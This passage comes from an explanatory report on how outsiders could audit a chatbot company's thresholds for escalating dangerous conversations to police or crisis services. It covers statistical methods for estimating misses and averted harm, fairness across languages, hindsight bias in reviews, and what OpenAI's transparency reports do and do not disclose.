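To estimate how many cases the threshold misses, an auditor can review a random sample of the conversations below it, sampling more heavily just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for this. With ten misses among 94,915 unflagged users, a uniform sample of 1,000 would contain none about nine times out of ten, and finding none would still be consistent with as many as 285 misses. If eight of the ten misses are among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged users, a sample of 1,000 from that group would find one or two, each representing five.

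Reviewers should not know the score while they read. Even then, they can judge only whether a conversation looks dangerous, and the psychologists in the study by Areias and colleagues often disagreed about that. Random review also means strangers read the private conversations of people who gave no sign of being in danger.

Auditors could measure real outcomes by linking accounts to death registers or hospital records, as the studies of health-record programs did. An independent body could do the matching and give the company only totals. But the records arrive late, differ between countries, and omit people who planned violence and then gave up the idea. The company would also have to know who its users are. If users learned that they could be traced to a death register and stopped confiding in the chatbot, the audit would make the escalation system it was measuring less effective.

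Records of what happened after a flag still omit the harm that was averted. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction that adds back the harm the model's alerts prevented. In the example with 54 remaining harms, an auditor who knew that help averts 40% of harms would divide 54 by 0.6 and recover the 90 true alarms. An auditor who wrongly believed the figure was 20% would get 67 or 68.

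In Ansari and colleagues' simulations, the uncorrected figures understated sensitivity by about 40% and predictive value by about 65% once the model had raised the probability of intervention by 16 percentage points. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values. However, the method requires a sound estimate of the intervention's effect, which nobody has for police visits. It also assumes a single prediction per patient, whereas a chatbot may assess a user after every message. *Prediction Under Interventions* (Keogh and Van Geloven, 2024) develops related methods for judging predictions against what would have happened under a different treatment.

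Comparing people just above the cutoff with people just below it could provide the missing estimate. Two users with scores of 15.9% and 16.1% are in almost the same danger, but only the second gets a dispatch. If people just above the cutoff fare better, the dispatch is probably the reason. This comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, measures the marginal effect that a threshold depends on.

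The comparison fails if reviewers move worrying cases over the cutoff, because the two groups then differ in ways the scores don't capture. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) makes the general point that nobody can adjust for information the decision-maker used but didn't record. The comparison also needs many people. With the earlier values, 14.4% of people near the dispatch cutoff would come to harm after a handoff and 9.6% after a dispatch, and an auditor would need about 700 people on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company that made 200 police reports a quarter would take most of a year to report that many people, and few of them would be near the cutoff. At the cutoff between a crisis line and a handoff, where both the danger and the difference are smaller, the auditor would need more than 90,000 people on each side.

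Randomising avoids the problem of reviewers' hidden knowledge. Ansari and colleagues discuss withholding a model's output for randomly chosen patients, and note that this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on it. A company could randomise between two mild responses when either would be acceptable, though nobody could defend randomising whether to call an ambulance for an overdose. At the threshold between the two mild responses, their expected losses are equal by definition, so sending half of the 2.4% cases to a counsellor and giving the other half a crisis number would not increase the expected loss.

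Such a trial could measure an outcome more common than death, such as contacting a crisis line. If 10% of users do so after one message and 12% after another, about 3,800 people in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. The trial would show which message leads to more calls, but how much a call helps would remain uncertain. Balcarcel and colleagues add that trials can take years, by which time patients and practice have changed. A chatbot company could recruit users much faster, but it also changes its models far more often than a hospital changes its practice.

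Standard statistical corrections need no new data, but they often fail even when the record contains everything the decision-maker saw, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. If reviewers never escalate a certain kind of message, there may be no outcomes of that kind to give extra weight to. They suggest filling some of the gaps with cases on which experts consistently agree. That is reasonable for "I have just taken all the tablets", but where experts share a blind spot, an auditor who relied on their agreement would mistake it for knowledge.

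### Testing for unequal treatment

A detector may work worse in Korean than in English, or flag a dialect's ordinary exaggeration as a threat. An auditor might start by comparing each group's hit rate, the share of its escalations that were justified. The idea is that if one group's hit rate is lower, the company must be escalating that group's members on weaker evidence.

That inference can fail when risk is distributed differently in the two groups. In the table, the company escalates speakers of language A when the probability is above 10%, but speakers of language B only when it is above 20%.

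| Probability of danger | Speakers of A | Speakers of B |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 800, all escalated | 800, none escalated |
| 25% | None | 1,000, all escalated |
| 65% | 200, all escalated | None |
| Total escalated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Really in danger, of those escalated | 250 | 250 |
| Hit rate | 25% | 25% |

The hit rates are identical, yet 800 speakers of B get no help at a level of risk at which speakers of A do. About 120 of them are in danger. If the company applied the 10% threshold to everyone, the hit rate for B would fall to 21%, and an auditor who relied on hit rates would accuse the company of discrimination even though it had stopped discriminating.

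Borderline cases are a better test, since they show how likely danger must be in each group before the company acts. Calibration within each group also matters. If a score of 15% corresponds to a true probability of 15% in one language and 30% in another, a cutoff of 15% for both means that danger must be twice as likely in the second language before the company acts.

The auditor can't expect every measure to be equal across groups with different rates of danger. If sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 95% in both groups, the predictive value is 1.8% in a group where one person in 1,000 is in danger and 3.5% in a group where two are. Making the predictive values equal would require unequal error rates. The organisation has to say which disparity it considers unfair, preferably before it sees the results.

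Missing outcomes make auditing harder. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) observes that, under selective labels, comparisons based on people's true outcomes have no unique answer without added assumptions. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* cites research showing that labels become biased when doctors test some patients more readily than others. If British death records are easier to obtain than Brazilian ones, the detector could seem to miss more people in Britain only because more of its misses there are discovered. Small samples also make estimates imprecise. If an auditor knows of ten people in danger who write in a particular language, and the detector caught nine, its true sensitivity could be anywhere between about 56% and nearly 100%.

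An auditor can test whether the system treats languages and dialects equally without data on outcomes. The auditor prepares pairs of messages that differ only in language or dialect, has clinicians who speak both confirm that they express the same danger, and compares the responses. The man's sentence about Friday would be a good candidate, because its wry tone may survive translation into one language but not another. The test should include the human reviewers, because even if the classifier treats both messages the same, one may wait longer for a reviewer who can read it.

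### Reviewing a miss without hindsight

Warning signs look obvious after a death because people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. If the man with the resignation letter dies on Friday, people will see his question about finding a home for the dog as a farewell, but they will forget it if he moves to a flat that doesn't allow pets.

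The best protection is a record that reviewers write before they know the outcome. It should contain their estimate of the probability, the evidence for and against, the milder responses they considered, and what would have changed their minds. They need to write one for cases they dismiss as well as those they escalate, so that auditors can check the calibration of their estimates in the same way as the detector's. OpenAI explained its decision on the Tumbler Ridge account in a letter after the attack. A note dated June 2025 would be better evidence of what the reviewers thought, whichever side it favoured.

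An auditor can also hide the outcome from a review panel. Suppose a panel receives 20 conversations with similar scores, one of which ended in a death, and reads each only up to the moment of decision. If repeated panels pick out the fatal case no more often than chance, the original reviewers probably didn't overlook anything. If a panel would have escalated 15 of the 20, including the fatal one, the company's threshold was higher than the panel's, and the managers have to decide whether catching the fatal case would have justified 14 more false alarms. This won't work if the panel already knows the case from the news, so the auditor should run such panels routinely instead of waiting for a disaster.

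False alarms deserve the same treatment, since a report may have been reasonable when the company made it even if the police then found nothing.

Written reasons can also be used as evidence in lawsuits, and reviewers who expect a lawyer to read their notes may write as little as possible. A law that protected careful records made at the time of the decision would make honest notes more likely.

### What to publish

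Outsiders can audit only what a company discloses. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 620 government requests for information such as names and payment records, 146 for the content of conversations, and 28 emergency requests. It also lists 126,597 reports to the American tipline for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* says the company received ten emergency requests in the previous six months and disclosed data in response to one.

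These are cases in which the authorities approached OpenAI. The transparency page doesn't include the cases OpenAI referred to the police, so a reader can't find the 200 referrals there or learn what became of them.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes a fuller set of figures, which European law requires in a standard format. They cover moderation by violation type and detection method, the median time to act, user complaints and the use of automated tools. The format was designed for content moderation, so it suits emergencies poorly. A median of "0 hours" can mean up to 30 minutes, which is a long time after an overdose. The median for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many cases each contains. If 1,000 cases in one subcategory took an hour each and two cases in another took 100 hours each, the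 category would show about 50 hours. The company also counts warnings to users as "suspension" of the service, so even simple counts need to be published with their definitions.

A report that let outsiders judge a threshold would need at least the following.

| Measure | What a reader could check | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, human reviews and dismissals, by type of danger | How selective each stage is | EU moderation actions by category |
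| Referrals, by type, recipient and country | Who receives reports, and about what | One quarterly total for police referrals |
| Outcomes: danger confirmed, no danger found, unknown | Predictive value, within limits | Links to two news reports |
| Time from message to review, and to contact with the person | Whether help could arrive in time | EU median time to act |
| Complaints, and how many the company upheld | Errors that users noticed | EU complaints |
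| Injuries, detentions and other harm after intervention | The cost of an escalation | Nothing |
| Changes in how often users disclose danger | Deterrence | One estimate, 0.15% of weekly users |

The "unknown" category is essential because without it, a company could count every arrest as a confirmed danger, even though the person may have been arrested only for their words, and every uneventful visit as a false alarm, even though it may have saved someone. For timing, the slowest cases matter more than the median. If 51 of 100 reviews take an hour and the others take a week, the median is still an hour. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group reviewing ChatGPT messages could not keep up with the disturbing content, a problem that medians might not show.

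Deterrence is the hardest item to measure. If the share of users who mention suicidal plans fell from 0.15% to 0.12% after a widely reported police visit, some users might have stopped disclosing their plans, but others might have moved to a rival chatbot, or the company might have changed its classifier. Introducing a new policy in some regions before others and running an anonymous survey at the same time would help to separate these explanations. If the classifier changed, the company would also have to run the old one alongside the new one for a while to keep the counts comparable.

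OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, on the months from July to December 2026, should appear early in 2027. Rijo writes that the reports will describe how the company detects and responds to violence and other dangers, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". The announcement didn't list any measures or commit OpenAI to publishing bans, error rates or referrals by country.

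### Who could check the figures

A company that writes its own report chooses what to leave out, and there does not yet seem to be an external standard specifically for auditing escalation thresholds. The closest development is described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026. OpenAI brought in four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, which an auditor of police referrals would also need. But testing whether a model behaves as intended is different work from finding out what happened to a user after a police visit.

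Medicine has more experience with prediction tools but hasn't solved this problem either. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, doesn't require researchers to report how a model's predictions, and the treatments that follow, affect its performance once it is in use. They want regulators to keep checking such models after approval, and hospitals to measure how consistently staff follow the models' advice. A chatbot auditor would likewise need a log of what people did after each flag, because a detector whose alarms rarely come true may be inaccurate, or its reviewers may be preventing the harm it predicts.
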